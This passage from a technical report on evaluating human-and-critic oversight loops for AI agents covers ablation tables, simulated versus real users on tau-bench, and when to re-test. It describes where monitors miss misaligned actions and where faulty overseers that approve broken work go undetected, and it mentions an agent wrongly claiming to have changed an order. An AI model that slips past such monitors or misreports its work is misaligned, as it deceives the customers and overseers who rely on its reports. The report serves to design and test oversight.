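If the loop improves on the actor alone, the designer still has to remove or replace one part at a time to find out which part caused the improvement. The table applies this method to the example with 200 misaligned actions.

| Condition | Reviews | Misaligned actions carried out | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Full loop | 240 | 56 | 4 |
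| Full loop, but retry without feedback | 240 | 56 | 4 |
| Alerts at random, at the same rate | 240 | 157 | 10 |
| Critic without human | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Human reviewing everything | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |

Comparing the critic's alerts with random ones shows how much the critic's choice of actions matters. With random alerts, the person reviews as many actions as in the full loop but stops only 43 misaligned ones instead of 144. The random alerts have to come at the same rate as the critic's, because the number of interventions can itself affect the result. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57.0% without interventions, 48.3% when Vasudev and colleagues intervened at random at 20% of steps, and 41.7% at 50%.

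If the critic blocks everything it flags without asking anyone, it stops 16 more misaligned actions than the full loop, but it also blocks 76 more good ones. In this example, the person therefore helps by approving good actions that the critic wrongly flagged. A designer who counted only the misaligned actions carried out would conclude that the person made things worse.

Because the critic misses some misaligned actions, having a person review everything stops 36 more of them than the full loop does, but it takes 760 more reviews. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the table assumes that the reviewer is as careful on the thousandth review as on the first.

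If the actor retries without feedback, these counts stay the same, but the number of stopped tasks it repairs changes. If a retry alone repairs 25% of them, it rescues 36 tasks, so the feedback accounts for only 50 of the 86 rescues.

Each condition should be run several times on the same tasks. Vasudev and colleagues' GLM actor, without a critic, scored 74%, 71% and 66% in three runs on the same 100 HotPotQA questions. A five-point difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance.

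### Whether simulated users predict results with real people

Running all these conditions with people would be expensive, so most researchers simulate the user with an LLM, as Fang and colleagues did for most of their feedback. Several studies have compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests according to a company's policies.

The largest study is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

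Simulated customers make the agent's job easier than people do. They give more details at once, rarely express annoyance and politely try another approach when the agent makes a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns. Prompting a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of these features more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

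In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the customer can change an agent's score by nearly nine percentage points. The same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

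Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to how the tasks were chosen, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth try. Averaging across the six levels can also hide these errors. Simulated success averages 50% by construction, and the agent's average with American participants was 45.2%, about five points lower. But the typical gap at a single level was 15 points, with the simulated rate too high at some levels and too low at others.

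The simulator was also a worse substitute for some people than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% against 50.6%). A designer who tests only with simulated users could miss that the agent serves some customers badly.

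More realistic simulators may help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which assistants scored lower when tested with simulators trained on real conversations. But a lower score does not prove that a simulator is realistic. Four specialised simulators in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study also produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions.

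#### Rankings and ratings

Simulated users may be more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how well one will do. *GAUGE* (2026) used simulated users to rank 25 agents and got nearly the same order as an automatic check of the results (a rank correlation of 0.94). However, satisfaction was unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. Agreement with an automatic check also doesn't show that real customers would rank the agents in the same order.

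Automatic checks can also be wrong. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, people said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had marked as successes were failures or only partly successful. The benchmark accepts only one final state of the database, so it can reject a valid alternative. But customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that wrongly claims to have changed an order. It therefore makes sense to report both the benchmark's results and people's ratings, and to examine the cases where they disagree.

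Training can improve simulated ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulators' ratings with real users' ratings in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. At every model size, the trained simulators agreed with the users more closely than prompted ones did.

#### Simulators that approve broken work

A high realism score doesn't guarantee that a simulator is suitable for testing oversight. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulated user in ten ways, such as changing its goal or instructing it to accept broken work. They checked whether existing scoring methods gave the damaged versions lower scores. Three sets of measures from earlier studies detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected a user who favoured one agent, and their combined scores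 were higher for users who accepted broken work than for normal ones.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but not under all conditions. When up to half of the sessions in a group came from users who approved broken work, the measures of group behaviour were no better than chance at distinguishing that group from a normal one. These measures distinguished the two reliably only when every session had this fault.

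A test of the loop needs to detect when an overseer approves broken work, because this lowers $h$. The people in the τ-bench studies made requests and judged the service, but they did not decide how to respond to a critic's alerts, so $h$ can't be estimated from those studies. A designer has to measure it in tests with human overseers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. This set should cover every type of work and include easy and hard tasks. The report should state whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stayed the same. Trying several simulators, as Wu and colleagues did on part of their benchmark, shows whether a result depends on one model. However, all the simulators may be too cooperative in the same way.

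### Testing in an environment that changes

In a dynamic environment, two runs of the same task soon differ. If the critic stops the actor from buying shades in one run, the actor goes back to the search page, while in the other run it has already bought them. The designer therefore can't compare the runs step by step or reuse a user's recorded answers, because "Yes, that one" may refer to a different product in the second run.

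Zhou, Hsu and colleagues handle this by starting both runs from the same opening message and files, with a new agent and a separate workspace for each. The simulated user gets a description of the original user's goal, requirements and preferences, and responds to what the agent does in that run. The same setup can be used to compare a loop with and without a critic. The program copies the starting state for each condition, runs each one separately, and compares the final results and any harm along the way.

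Some changes don't come from the actor, such as a price rise after the check. To test for this, the designer can schedule such changes at a specific stage in the loop, for example by raising the price after the person approves but before the order goes through. A fixed time or step number would be less useful, because the two conditions reach the same stage at different times. The program should detect the new price and ask the person again.

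The simulated person should also take a realistic amount of time to answer. If approval is immediate, the environment has no time to change, so the test can't reveal outdated approvals.

The user's goal can also change, as it does in 18 HAS-Bench tasks. A critic that compares the actor's work with the original request could then flag a correct action or approve one the user no longer wants. The critic therefore needs to receive the new instruction, and the test must score the outcome against it.

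### When to repeat the tests

A new actor changes several of the loop's metrics at once. Suppose an upgrade halves the misaligned actions in the example from 200 to 100, mostly by eliminating the obvious ones. If the critic catches only 60 of the 100 subtler errors that remain and raises 90 false alarms, its precision falls from 67% to 40%. The number of misaligned actions carried out falls only from 56 to 46.

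The new actor may also respond differently to people. In HAS-Bench, working with a simulated person raised GPT-4.1's success rate on research tasks from 13.3% to 66.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at zero. Claude submitted a final proposal for 87% of the tasks but involved the person less than any other agent. Llama 3.1 8B involved the person much more on coding tasks but still gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't do the work. These are older models, but the differences between them show why one actor's results can't be assumed to hold for another.

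A new critic also needs a new test, even if it is larger than the old one. Vasudev and colleagues trained four versions of their failure predictor with 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion, and none was more accurate overall than the smaller one. One version had an AUROC of 0.918 for steps by Qwen but 0.509 for steps by GLM, which is hardly better than guessing. If they had tested it only on Qwen's steps, they would have considered it usable.

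The designer should repeat the tests after any change to the actor's model, instructions or tools, or to the critic, its threshold or the way it corrects the actor. The designer should also repeat them for a different kind of task or a new group of reviewers. The first test can be small, such as running the critic on stored errors from the new actor. If the critic's recall has not dropped, the designer can run a paired pilot of about 50 tasks to check whether correction still helps more than it harms. If a change affects what the reviewers see, the designer must also measure $h$ again with people.

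Between tests, reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions can reveal errors that the critic misses, but only if the sample is large enough. In the example with 20 misaligned actions, the critic leaves 886 actions unflagged, four of which are misaligned. A sample of 100 would have about a 62% chance of missing all four.
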